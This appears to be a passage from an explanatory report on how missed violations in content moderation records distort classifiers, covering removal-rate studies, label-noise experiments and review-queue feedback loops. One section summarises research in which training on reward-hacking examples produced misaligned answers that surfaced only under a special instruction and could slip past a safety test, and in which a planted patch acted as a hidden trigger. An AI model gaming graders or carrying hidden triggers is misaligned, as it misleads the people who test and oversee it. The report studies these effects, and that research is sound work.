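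Moderators removed 4.86% of all violations in the first period and 10.54% in the second. The rate doubled partly because moderators removed more and partly because there were fewer violations. For every 1,000 comments left up, removed violations rose from about 3 to 5, while violations still up fell from about 63 to 43. The researchers note that leaked Facebook documents gave a similar removal rate for hate speech, 3–5%, although it is unclear how Facebook measured it.

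The introduction also reports a recall of 0.99 for the classifiers, which would mean that they found 99% of all violations. The hand check suggests a lower recall, because 1% of the 400 comments checked below the threshold were violations, and most comments fall below the threshold. In one simulation of the subreddit r/videos, the classifiers flagged 1,249 of 5,000 comments, of which about 250 would be violations. One percent of the other 3,751 is about 38 more, so the classifiers would have missed about 13% of the violations. The prevalence estimates allow for these misses, but the allowance for 2016–2017 is based on only four violations among the 400 comments checked.

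Moderators' past removals suggested the norms, and crowdworkers applied them to decide which comments were violations. The crowdworkers saw each comment by itself, so they could not identify comments that break a norm only in the context of a conversation. This probably makes the count of missed violations too low. But some communities allow things that the norms prohibit. A moderator who leaves up a pornographic link in a pornographic subreddit, for example, hasn't missed a violation. Excluding political and adult communities lowers the 2016–2017 prevalence only to 5.26%, so such exceptions probably don't account for most of the violations counted.

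Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Content Moderation*, looked for mistakes in a different set of Reddit records. They collected 1.8 million comments from 56 subreddits in four languages and checked which ones the moderators had removed. They then scored a sample of 1,000 removed and 1,000 unremoved English comments with two kinds of classifier, one trained to detect offensive language and the other trained on the moderators' removals.

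Both kinds of classifier flagged 43 comments that moderators had left up. Ye and colleagues considered most of these highly offensive and attributed the moderators' decisions to human error. Neither kind flagged 477 comments that moderators had removed. The researchers attributed these disagreements to the classifiers, since moderators also remove comments for self-promotion or for being off topic, though they did find some benign comments among those removed.

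This method would miss any type of violation that moderators never removed. One kind of classifier learned from the moderators' decisions, so it would give those comments low scores, and they would not be among the 43. The researchers' judgment of what is offensive also differs from a subreddit's rules. In a sample they labeled by hand, about 28% of removed comments were offensive, as were about 20% of the comments that stayed up.

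### Some violations are removed far more often than others

Park and colleagues also estimated removal rates by type of violation, which is the closest public data come to showing how e(x) varies. They had annotators sort a sample of removed comments by the norm they broke, then combined the results with their estimates for comments left up.

| Type of violation | Share that moderators removed, 2016–2017 |
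|---|---|
| Links to pornography | 34.53% |
| Abuse or criticism of moderators | 26.17% |
| Accusing someone of being too sensitive | 12.87% |
| Inflammatory political claims | 4.30% |
| Misogynistic or vulgar slurs | 4.13% |

The highest rate is more than eight times the lowest, about the same ratio as in the invented example of celebrity scams and coded threats. If a classifier learns the true probability multiplied by the enforcement rate, a comment with an 80% chance of containing a forbidden slur would score 0.033, slightly lower than the 0.035 for a comment with a 10% chance of containing a forbidden link.

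Some of the differences have likely explanations. Many subreddits use AutoModerator, a program that removes comments containing listed words or web addresses, so pornographic links are easy to catch. Moderators presumably notice abuse aimed at themselves. The low rate for political claims may partly come from a change in definition. The original norm concerned opposing views about Donald Trump, and Park and colleagues broadened it to inflammatory claims against either side, so they may have counted some comments as missed that moderators never meant to remove.

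Classifiers seem to learn such patterns. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) describes a test of 60 classifiers trained on Reddit removals, using 50 chatbot-written comments that contained the word "mod", short for moderator, but didn't criticize anyone. Sixteen classifiers flagged all 50. The comments' artificial style may have contributed, but moderators in many communities also removed real comments containing the word at high rates. The classifiers had apparently learned what these moderators do, which may be stricter than what their rules require.

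Park and colleagues also report that violations left up in 2016–2017 averaged 5.14 on a scale of emotional language, while removed comments averaged 0.74. This difference is harder to interpret because the second group seems to include all removed comments, most of which broke none of the eight norms. Emotional violations might be more likely to escape removal, or the gap may only show that spam and off-topic remarks are less emotional than insults.

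Removal rates alone can't settle such questions. In Ye and colleagues' data, moderators removed 1.87% of the English comments used for training and 0.23% of the French ones. *Not All Comments are Equal* (Zosa, Shekhar and colleagues, 2021) reports that moderators at the Croatian newspaper 24sata blocked 5.06% of comments in the technology section and 10.39% in the entertainment section. The rates by type of violation are more informative than these totals because someone also examined the comments that moderators had left up.

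### Personal attacks on Wikipedia

Wikipedia bans personal attacks, and its administrators can warn or block people who make them. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) estimated how common these attacks are by having at least ten crowdworkers judge each comment in a sample from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Of 37,611 comments drawn at random, 0.9% were attacks. To give a classifier enough examples of attacks, the researchers added 78,126 comments that blocked users had written around the time of a block, and 16.9% of these were attacks.

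This classifier was trained on crowdworkers' labels, so it did not learn the administrators' habits. Wulczyn and colleagues applied it to the discussions from 2015 and checked whether the writer of each apparent attack was warned or blocked within seven days. This happened in 11.3% of cases. Only 63% of the flagged comments were real attacks, so the researchers divided 11.3% by 0.63 and concluded that 17.9% of real attacks led to a warning or a block.

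This division assumes that no sanction followed a comment the classifier flagged by mistake. If sanctions followed 5% of those comments, the figure for real attacks would be 15%. The estimate also omits attacks that the classifier missed, and it counts sanctions against people, not deletions. According to the paper, editors usually remove attacks quickly, so someone may have noticed many of the other 82%, but a dataset that used sanctions as labels would still record them as harmless.

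The chance of a sanction also rose with the number of attacks a person had made, and a new attack was more likely to lead to a block if the person had been blocked before. Administrators may watch repeat offenders more closely, or repeat offenders may write worse attacks. Either way, sanctions overrepresent them, while users with fewer than five attacks that year wrote almost 80% of the attacks. A classifier trained on sanctions and users' histories might therefore give a clean record too much weight as evidence that a comment is not an attack.

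The crowdworkers agreed with one another only moderately, scoring 0.45 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wulczyn and colleagues acknowledge that they knew little about the crowdworkers, who may have understood "personal attack" differently from Wikipedia's own community.

### Comments that nobody checked

Moderators on a Slovak news discussion platform worked from user reports, which is the closest match to how cases reach specialists. In *Improving Moderation of Online Discussions via Interpretable Neural Models*, Švec, Pikuliak and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on more than 20 million of the platform's comments. They labelled comments that moderators had removed for insults, racism, profanity or spam as inappropriate and all others as appropriate, so an insult that nobody reported was labelled appropriate without being checked.

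The researchers say that moderators missed many inappropriate comments over the years and blocked many appropriate ones because they were in bad threads, but they don't estimate either number. Their best classifiers agreed with the labels for 79.4% of a test set that was half appropriate and half inappropriate. Interviews with moderators suggested that the true accuracy might be slightly higher, but only a new review of the comments could confirm this. Because the labels come from the moderators' past decisions, the study can't show how many violations the moderators missed.

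Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos (2017), working with the Greek sports portal Gazzetta, avoided this problem in *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation*. They had about 5.2 million comments, but the portal employed no moderators before 2015, and most of the comments were from that period. They used the full collection to teach their models how Greek commenters use words, which requires no labels. They used only the 1.45 million comments from the moderated period to teach the models which comments to reject.

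Shekhar, Pranjić and colleagues (2020), in *Automating News Comment Moderation with Limited Resources*, studied over 60 million comments from two Croatian newspapers, 24sata and Večernji List, and the Estonian weekly Eesti Ekspress. Moderators at Večernji List blocked very few comments before 2013, and those at 24sata very few before 2016. The rates later peaked at just over 15% and 7.8%, respectively. Growth in the number of comments did not explain the change, so the researchers think the newspapers became stricter and put more effort into moderation. They expected the older records to contain many violations marked as acceptable, and trained their classifiers only on comments from 2019.

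The best classifier's agreement with 24sata's moderators fell steadily when it was tested on earlier years, from 80% for 2019 to 72% for 2016. The older labels may be worse, but the topics and vocabulary also changed, and the test can't separate these causes. The change to the prisoner-of-war rule in Sudan could leave a similar break in Meta's data.

### Records that do not name the rule

Researchers can't learn much about a single rule without knowing which rule the moderators applied, and Reddit's records seldom include this. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analyzes five years of logs from 24 subreddits that chose to make them public. Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments in the logs (16%) came with a reason that the researchers could interpret. In many cases the moderators had reviewed a whole discussion thread, so their decision is weak evidence about any one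 comment in it.

Newspapers that do record a reason for blocking a comment can use their rules very differently. Both Croatian newspapers prohibit threats against users, administrators, journalists and the people in articles. In the 2019 training data that Shekhar and colleagues assembled, 24sata's moderators cited this rule for 20 of 49,623 blocked comments, while Večernji List's moderators cited it for 6,548 of 43,018.

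One newspaper's readers probably didn't make hundreds of times as many threats as the other's. Moderators at 24sata may prefer to cite verbal abuse when both rules fit, because it leads to only a minor warning, while a threat leads to a major one. But threats also carry a major warning at Večernji List, where moderators often cite the rule against them. Shekhar and colleagues suggest that the rules are ambiguous and that each team has developed its own habits.

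A threat classifier trained on 24sata's labels would have 20 positive examples, and an unknown number of other threats would be labelled "abuse". A classifier that only decides whether to block a comment would be unaffected, because both rules lead to the same decision.

### Comments that cannot be judged alone

Even a careful second reading may not reveal whether a comment breaks a rule. One comment that 24sata blocked asked what the problem was, since the person in question had lived and worked "under that symbol". The symbol was probably a swastika, but a reader would need the earlier discussion to confirm this.

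Weber, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Guardians*, measured how often reader comments from German newspapers lack the context needed to judge whether they are hate speech. They used a dataset in which professional moderators and other experts had labeled comments as hate speech or not. These labels were made for research and don't record which comments the newspapers removed. Four people who knew the labeling guidelines judged 91 of the comments again and marked those that didn't give them enough context. They marked 18, 21, 42 and 45 comments, or between 20% and 49%.

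The wide range shows that people also disagree about when they need more context. An annotator who rarely asks for it may be better at reading hints or just more willing to guess. All four annotators gave the same label to 51 of the comments, and in five cases they agreed that the original label was wrong.

Weber and colleagues then checked more of the data by using GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, to find comments where its answer differed from the label. Three people independently judged 313 of these comments, and their majority judgment changed 201 labels, 137 to hate speech and 64 to not hate speech. This raised the share of test data labeled hate speech from 20.7% to 25.2%.

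These numbers don't give an error rate for the whole dataset, because nobody rechecked the comments on which GPT-4o and the original label agreed. A veiled insult that both missed would still be labeled harmless. The researchers also point out that this way of selecting comments favors GPT-4o in later comparisons, since every corrected label now matches its answer.

Better labels would not help much if the context is missing. In *Context-Aware Content Moderation for German Newspaper Comments*, Krejca (2025) reviews the available German-language datasets and finds that several contain no context, while others add little more than the article's title. The dataset that Weber and colleagues used records whether the annotator had enough context, but not the context itself. A later reader can therefore see that a label was a guess but can't improve on it.

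### When moderators look again

Shekhar and colleagues returned about 350 comments to 24sata's moderators for a second decision. The moderators' second decisions are a better standard than crowdworkers' opinions because the moderators know the newspaper's rules and have the authority to apply them. But the researchers chose only comments on which their best classifier had disagreed with the original decision, so the results cover only doubtful cases.

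The moderators now blocked 19 of the 101 comments they had originally left up, and allowed 120 of the 244 they had originally blocked. They had therefore missed some violations, but in this sample they more often reversed a decision to block. They also cited a different rule for 81 of the 124 comments they still blocked.

At Gazzetta, a second review also led to fewer rejections. The portal sometimes told its moderators to be stricter, for instance during violent events. Pavlopoulos and colleagues wanted labels for normal conditions, so they had five annotators judge 1,500 of the comments again. The share of rejected comments fell from 29% to 22%, a net drop of 106. More labels than that may have changed, since some comments could have moved from accepted to rejected. The annotators were also fallible, and any two of them agreed on about 81% of comments.

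These newsrooms clearly record some harmless comments as violations. A platform that trains a broad classifier on frontline decisions would therefore have both these errors and missed violations in its data.

Moderators on Reddit also overrule one another. In the logs that Alipour and colleagues studied, 13.5% of actions were part of disputes, in which at least two moderators made opposite decisions about the same comment. Disputes were relatively common over trolling and brigading (organized raids on another community). These violations depend on the writer's intent, which the text often doesn't show. Spam and formatting errors caused fewer disputes.

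Moderators in the study include bots. In 93% of disputes where a bot acted first and a person acted last, the person restored a comment the bot had removed. An engineer who built a training set from the first decisions would label these comments as violations, while one who used the last decisions would label them as acceptable.

When one moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had served 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced moderators. That may be right, but 51 days is a modest difference among people who can serve for years, and the last decision is not necessarily correct. The logs also include only comments that someone acted on, so they can reveal disagreements but not violations that everyone overlooked.

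Pavlopoulos and colleagues also tested a classifier trained on the original moderators' decisions against both sets of labels for the 1,500 comments. The chance that it ranked a random rejected comment above a random accepted one was 80% by the moderators' labels and 85% by the five annotators' labels. The classifier thus agreed better with the annotators than with the moderators whose decisions it was trained on. This is probably because a majority of five makes fewer careless mistakes than one busy moderator, and training on more than a million decisions also averages out many such mistakes. Averaging would not help the classifier catch a kind of violation that the moderators consistently left up.

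## How neural networks respond to random and systematic label errors

If reviewers miss a random 300 of the 1,000 celebrity scams in the training data, an ideal classifier can still learn to recognize new ones. But if the 300 are the ones in Portuguese, it learns to treat Portuguese scams as harmless. Experiments show much the same contrast in neural networks, which learn from limited examples and can memorize them.

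A neural network is a classifier with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training goes through the examples in small batches and, after each batch, changes the parameters a little by the average of the corrections for its examples. Corrections from randomly wrong labels mostly cancel out or are outweighed by the more numerous corrections from correct labels. When wrongly labeled examples share a visible feature, their corrections point in the same direction and add up.

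### Memorizing wrong labels

Networks don't always average out label errors, because a large network can also memorize the label of each training example. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They gave every training picture a random label, so the labels had no relation to the pictures. One network still matched 100% of the labels. It was right on 9.8% of new pictures, about as often as guessing, while the same network trained on the true labels reached 86%. On ImageNet, with about a million pictures in 1,000 categories, a larger network matched 95.2% of random labels. A close match between a classifier and its training labels is therefore no evidence that the labels follow a rule. When the researchers randomized only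 some of the labels, the error rate on new pictures rose steadily with the share they had changed.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues found much more tolerance when they kept the number of correct labels fixed and added random ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every correct one. Since a random label is right one time in ten, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all the labels were random. This was enough because the errors were spread over nine wrong digits, so the correct digit was still the most common label for each picture. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random ones for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

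Rolnick and colleagues also tried concentrating the wrong labels on particular digits. With 20 noisy labels per correct one, accuracy held up until the most common wrong digit was almost as frequent as the right one. Labels for a rule enforced only on escalation are probably well past that point. If specialists record one violation in ten, the other nine are labeled "not violating", so the wrong label is nine times as common as the correct one. A yes-or-no label has only one wrong value, so every error falls on it.

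The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if networks learn the general pattern before they memorize the exceptions. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) reports this order in BERT, a language model often used to classify text. BERT's accuracy on correctly labeled text peaked, then fell sharply as it memorized the wrong labels. Engineers can avoid much of the damage by ending training near the peak (early stopping).

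Recent work on arithmetic shows the two stages more clearly. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on addition problems, some with wrong answers. By step 4,000, the models gave the right answer to nearly all of the mislabeled problems, although the training data never included those answers. Later they memorized the wrong answers and still solved new problems correctly. But *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks often memorized wrong labels faster than correct ones very early in training. With about 80% of labels wrong, the networks still recovered the true rule internally, but fitting the wrong labels suppressed it.

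In these experiments, one simple rule explains all the correct labels, and the wrong labels follow no pattern. Early stopping is less useful when the wrong labels have their own pattern, because the network can learn that pattern early too.

### Mistakes made by people and keyword lists

People's labeling mistakes have patterns. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid Mechanical Turk workers to label the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, three workers per picture. Individual workers were wrong about 18% of the time. The researchers built one set of labels by majority vote, and a harder set that used a wrong label wherever any of the three workers had given one.

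They then made an artificial version of each set with the same rate of confusion between each pair of classes. If workers had called a quarter of the trucks cars, so did the artificial labels, but for randomly chosen trucks instead of the ones that had confused people. The same network, with standard training, reached these accuracies on correctly labeled test pictures:

| Training labels | Share wrong | Human errors | Matched artificial errors |
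|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three workers | 9% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| A wrong label wherever a worker gave one | 40% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

With correct labels the network reached 92.9% accuracy, so human errors in 9% of the labels lowered accuracy nearly as much as artificial errors in 40%. Wei and colleagues explain that people tend to mislabel misleading or ambiguous pictures, and found that networks memorized these errors more easily than artificial ones. However, the gap was only 1.2 points on a similar dataset with 100 classes, and some training methods designed for noisy labels nearly closed it on CIFAR-10.

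Zhu and colleagues found a similar contrast in text. When they randomly changed 70% of the labels on English news articles, BERT's accuracy fell by only about 10%. They also used news texts in Hausa, a West African language, with labels from keyword lists. For example, a text that named an African country or its capital got the label "Africa". About half of these labels were wrong, and accuracy fell by up to 35% compared with training on correct labels.

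The researchers checked whether BERT's training penalty could identify the wrong labels. It identified random errors well, because BERT was slow to fit them. It was much worse at identifying keyword errors, because BERT fitted right and wrong labels at similar rates. The researchers suggest that errors tied to the words of a text may be easier to learn. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the English set had 108,000 training texts and the Hausa set had 2,045, and Rolnick and colleagues' results suggest that errors do more harm when correct examples are scarce.

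Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared two kinds of label error on the same data. They trained a model to choose among named options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. Its accuracy was 86.9% with the original labels. Accuracy fell by 3.4 percentage points when they changed 20% of the labels to other options at random, and by 7.4 points when they changed the same share to the option that models most often confused with the right one. The second drop was close to the 8.7 points lost when 40% of the labels were random errors.

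Khan and Misri ran each version of their experiment only once, with examples written entirely by language models. They also used the test items to decide which options were easily confused, which may exaggerate the difference. The label errors depended only on the correct answer, so the experiment doesn't cover errors tied to other features, such as a ticket's language.

### Errors in both directions and hidden violations

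Most of these experiments introduce label errors in every direction, so cats and dogs may be mislabeled as each other. Escalation-only rules mainly produce one kind of error, a violation recorded as harmless. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, worked out what a classifier learns in both situations. Their general formula is the one given earlier for the recorded share of violations, with terms for both this error and its reverse, a harmless case recorded as a violation.

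When reviewers are as likely to miss a violation as to flag a harmless post with the same features, a post's score moves toward 0.5 but never crosses it, provided the error rate is below one half. Menon and colleagues proved that this holds even if the error rate varies between kinds of posts. With enough data and a flexible classifier, a system that acts on scores above 0.5 still makes the right decisions. For example, if a post has a 60% chance of breaking the rule and reviewers get 30% of labels wrong in each direction, its score is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. If reviewers instead miss 30% of violations and never flag a harmless post, the score is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the system leaves the post up.

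The guarantee for two-way errors applies only at the 0.5 threshold. At any other threshold, engineers would have to know the error rate for each kind of post to get the same decisions as with correct labels.

Menon and colleagues also proved that a classifier can still rank posts correctly if labeling mistakes are most common in borderline cases and rarest in clear ones. Their proof also requires a condition on the difference between the two error rates. When the only mistakes are missed violations, this amounts to the probabilistic gap assumption, which is doubtful for escalation-only rules. In one test, they flipped 30% of the labels on handwritten sixes and sevens, mostly on the digits hardest to tell apart. Two simple models trained on these labels still classified 94% and 96% of new digits correctly.

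Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, also tested errors in both directions, using safety labels. Na trained a small moderation model on 127,465 conversations, labeled for whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the assistant had refused. The main measure was F1, which combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Randomly corrupting 30% of the training labels lowered the average F1 from 83.0 to 80.6. Na concludes that the model is robust to realistic label noise.

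Na's experiment is good evidence about random slips by reviewers but weak evidence about escalation-only rules, because its errors were unrelated to the content and went in both directions. The overall share of wrong labels can also be misleading when violations are rare. If 2% of posts break a rule and specialists record a tenth of them, 90% of the violations have the wrong label, but only 1.8% of all labels are wrong, far below the 30% in Na's experiment.

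*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025), a study of free-form answers, was much less reassuring. Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset. When 10% of this data was incorrect, the model became much worse at its tasks and much less safe than the original, which had been nearly perfect. Dangerous answers increased as the share of incorrect data rose, especially when the errors were subtle.

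The two results don't necessarily conflict. A flipped label in Na's data is a single wrong verdict, and the next flip may be in the opposite direction. A wrong answer written out in full is an example of how to behave, and many such answers may teach the same bad habit. A model that is nearly perfect before fine-tuning also has little room to improve from the correct examples, while the wrong ones can make it much worse. A stored moderation verdict is more like Na's labels in form, but missed violations resemble the wrong answers because they all push the model in the same direction.

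### When correct examples make an error more specific

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding correct examples can strengthen the effect of bad ones. They told a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but earlier research had found that one copy of a model can pick up another's traits from such data. A fresh copy trained on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A new copy trained on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

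Extra training time doesn't explain this, because training for just as long on the original 5,000 lists had no effect. In training sets of 30,000 lists, German answers were most common, at 59%, when 30% of the lists were Michael's. No answers were in German when all of the lists were Michael's or when none were.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the added lists show the model which feature matters. In Michael's lists, the name and the number task always appear together, and training connects German with the task because it is the larger part of each example. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so the German never appears. The other users' lists contain the same task without any trace of German, which leaves the name as the explanation. A simple statistical model captures the idea:

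L = 1 / (1 + c/n₁ + c/(a + q · n₂))

Here L is the strength of the effect when the name appears, n₁ is the number of Michael's lists, and n₂ is the number of added lists. The value of q runs from 0, if the added examples are unrelated to the task, to 1, if they match it exactly. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists connecting German with the task and with the name, respectively. With 5,000 lists from Michael and the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 without added lists and 0.76 with 100,000 matching ones. If the added examples are unrelated, L stays at 0.03. In the experiment, too, replacing all the added lists with general instructions eliminated the effect.

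The same thing happened with unsafe behavior. The researchers paired examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing it properly, with an instruction that only passing the grading script mattered. Under that instruction, a model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for a model without this training. When ordinary answers to similar tasks made up 80% of the training set, the rate rose to 15.7% under the instruction but was only 4.5% under a normal one, so a safety test without the special instruction would have missed the change.

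The experiment closest to moderation used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The researchers added a white patch to 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all 7. After training on these, the network classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7, although the training data included none of those digits with a patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%. The network had learned to treat the patch as a sign of a 7.

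These findings suggest a risk for rules that a platform enforces only in some contexts, though nobody appears to have tested this on moderation labels. Suppose a platform removes Sudanese videos of prisoners of war but labels similar videos from other countries "not violating". A classifier trained only on the mislabeled videos would learn that such videos are harmless everywhere. Adding the correctly labeled Sudanese videos would teach it to flag videos from Sudan. But the contrast would also let it associate "harmless" with the other countries, so the correct labels might do little to help it detect violations there.

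The digit experiment suggests that the error could also spread. A classifier that learns to treat a language or region as a sign of harmlessness might also miss kinds of violation that the training set doesn't contain for that language or region. The comparison is limited because Clarke and colleagues planted their triggers deliberately, whereas missed violations in moderation data vary widely and come with many other clues. Their language experiments also used two small models, and one learned to answer in German without any contrasting data once it had 50,000 or more of Michael's lists.

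### Whether more data or larger models would help

More training data can often overcome random label errors. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the training set grows. The proof requires that errors be spread evenly over the wrong classes and occur with a probability below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. That limit is 90% for ten classes and 50% for a yes-or-no label. Larger networks can also help. With 100 random labels for every correct one, the simplest network that Rolnick and colleagues tried reached 40% accuracy on handwritten digits, while a more complex one reached 91%.

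Increasing a model's size helps less when the label errors are consistent. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would split the probability evenly between the two solutions. When the errors were random, models with up to 26 million parameters gave the correct solution less than half, while a model with 86 million gave it 59%. When a single false rule produced the wrong solutions, models of every size gave the correct one between 43.5% and 48.8%. This was slightly below half because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, which made them more probable.

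Krestnikov then tested larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, on data in which each problem had many possible wrong solutions. When the models could learn which wrong solution would appear, the correct solution's share went from 5 points above half to 7 points below. There was one exception, which Krestnikov has no explanation for: models preferred the correct solution over a false rule that affected only the first multiplication. The contradictions in the data were also evenly balanced, which is a milder problem than a rule with nine missed violations for each recorded one.

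Adding more records from the same review process doesn't correct a systematic gap, because the new records have the same gap. A larger model might even pick up subtler signs that a post will never reach a specialist, such as regional slang.

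## How review queues shape later training data and accuracy figures

A platform's current model scores new posts, and the scores help decide which posts people review. The reviewers' decisions then become training labels for the next model. If the current model gives coded threats low scores, reviewers see few of them, and the next model has few examples to learn from. If engineers also measure accuracy on the reviewed posts, the accuracy figure can leave out the violations the model missed.

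### A model of the loop from predictive policing

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can plan their patrols. The crimes that officers discover on patrol then go into the data for the next forecast. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, wanted to explain an earlier simulation of drug policing in Oakland, California, in which such software kept sending officers back to the same neighborhoods whatever the true crime rate. They reduced the process to one officer, two areas and an urn of colored balls:

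1. The urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B. The share of each color is the software's current estimate of that area's share of crime.
2. Each day, the software draws a ball at random and puts it back. The officer patrols the matching area.
3. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
4. If the officer discovers one, the software adds a ball of that area's color. Otherwise the urn stays as it was.

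The area without a patrol can't gain a ball that day, however much crime it has.

Even if both areas have the same crime rate, the urn's final mix of red and black balls depends on the starting balls and on luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every final share of red from 0% to 100% is equally likely. An early discovery in one area makes the next patrol there more likely, and nothing brings the urn back to the true half-and-half split.

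If crime rates differ even slightly between two areas, the area with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, B should get about 52% of patrols. When B gets half the patrols, the next discovered crime is in B with a probability of 52%, and when B gets 60% of them, the probability is 62%. This probability is always a little above B's current share of patrols, so the share keeps rising. The higher crime rate counts twice because B yields more discoveries per patrol and those discoveries bring more patrols.

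This result describes the long run, which can take many patrols to reach. By a rough calculation that ignores random variation, an urn that starts with ten balls of each color would need about 21,000 patrols before B's share reached 61%. The loop is faster when the rates are further apart or when old records fade. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with estimates of drug use in Oakland, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. When paired with the runner-up, the area with the most recorded crime should have received 56.7% of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share moved toward 100%.

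### What independent reports change

Residents also report crimes, and these reports enter the data whether or not an officer was in the area. Let w be the weight of residents' reports in the data and x be B's share of patrols. On an average day, B then gains w · r + (1 − w) · x · d balls, where r is its rate of reported crime and d is the rate at which officers discover crime there. A gains balls in the same way, with its own rates and the remaining patrols. The urn settles where B's share of new balls equals x. For crime rates of 10% and 11%, the results are:

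| Weight of residents' reports | Share of patrols that B eventually gets |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 100% | 52.4% (the correct share) |

Reports therefore reduce the distortion considerably in this example, but they remove it only when the software ignores the officers' discoveries. Ensign and colleagues put more emphasis on the distortion that remains. In their simulation of PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, the loop persisted even with a large number of reports.

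The table assumes that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate. If residents of B reported crime at half that rate, a weight of 50% would give B about 37% of patrols even though it has more crime. User reports on a platform are probably uneven in the same way, and reports from Trusted Partners are probably even more uneven.

A resident's report counts in the policing model even if no officer follows it up, whereas a user's report of a post may have no effect on the training labels until somebody reviews it. The Ronaldo video had more than 50 reports but no review. When automated scores decide which reports people read, those reports are no longer independent of the model.

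Escalation-only rules add a further distortion. Suppose the two areas stand for two kinds of post. In the first kind, 10% of posts are spam, which frontline reviewers can record. In the second, 50% are coded threats, but only one threat in ten is recorded. A review then yields a recorded violation 10% of the time for the first kind and 5% for the second, so the urn model would eventually send every review to the first. Like a classifier, it follows the true probability of a violation multiplied by the enforcement rate, p(x) · e(x). Real queues are less extreme, because platforms also consider severity and expected views, and can reserve reviewers for particular subjects.

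Ensign and colleagues corrected the feedback loop by discarding some of the discoveries. If police go to one of two areas 90% of the time, the software drops 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. With this change, the simulated urns settled near the true proportions. PredPol's forecasts did too, although they remained noisy. The method requires knowing how likely each area was to get a patrol. A platform can calculate the chance of review for posts that its own model flags, but not easily for a post that a journalist happened to notice.

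### Payments that count as genuine by default

Credit card companies run a similar loop with real payments. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system in which a classifier scores every authorized payment and raises alerts about the riskiest. Investigators call the cardholders and label the payments genuine or fraudulent, but they can check only a few alerts each day. The other payments have no label at first. Cardholders dispute some of them, and the company counts any payment not disputed within a set period, such as a month, as genuine and adds it to the training data.

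This training set therefore includes unchecked negatives by design. Treating unchecked cases as negative is probably safer here than it would be for veiled threats, because cardholders receive statements and want their money back. The target of a threat may never see the post, and if she reports it, the report may go to a reviewer who can't apply the rule.

The researchers had data on more than 75 million payments, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent, and assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. A classifier trained only on the investigators' labels produced more precise alerts than one trained on the older, complete records or on a mixture of the two. But it was by far the worst at ranking all payments by risk. A company that judged classifiers only by their alerts could therefore choose one that ranks the other payments poorly. Training two separate classifiers and averaging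 their scores gave more precise alerts than training a single classifier on the mixture.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried a standard remedy for unrepresentative data, which gives more weight to examples that the selection process was unlikely to include. It made the alerts less precise, because the payments most likely to be fraudulent were also the most likely to be checked and so received the lowest weights. The same remedy worked when the researchers drew examples at random from payments above €500, because selection then depended on the amount and not on whether the payment was fraudulent. Escalation is more like the case in which the remedy failed, since partners and journalists pass on posts they already believe are harmful.

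The test labels presumably counted undisputed payments as genuine too. If so, the comparison can't show which classifier best finds fraud that cardholders overlook.

### A cartoon that stayed in a matching bank

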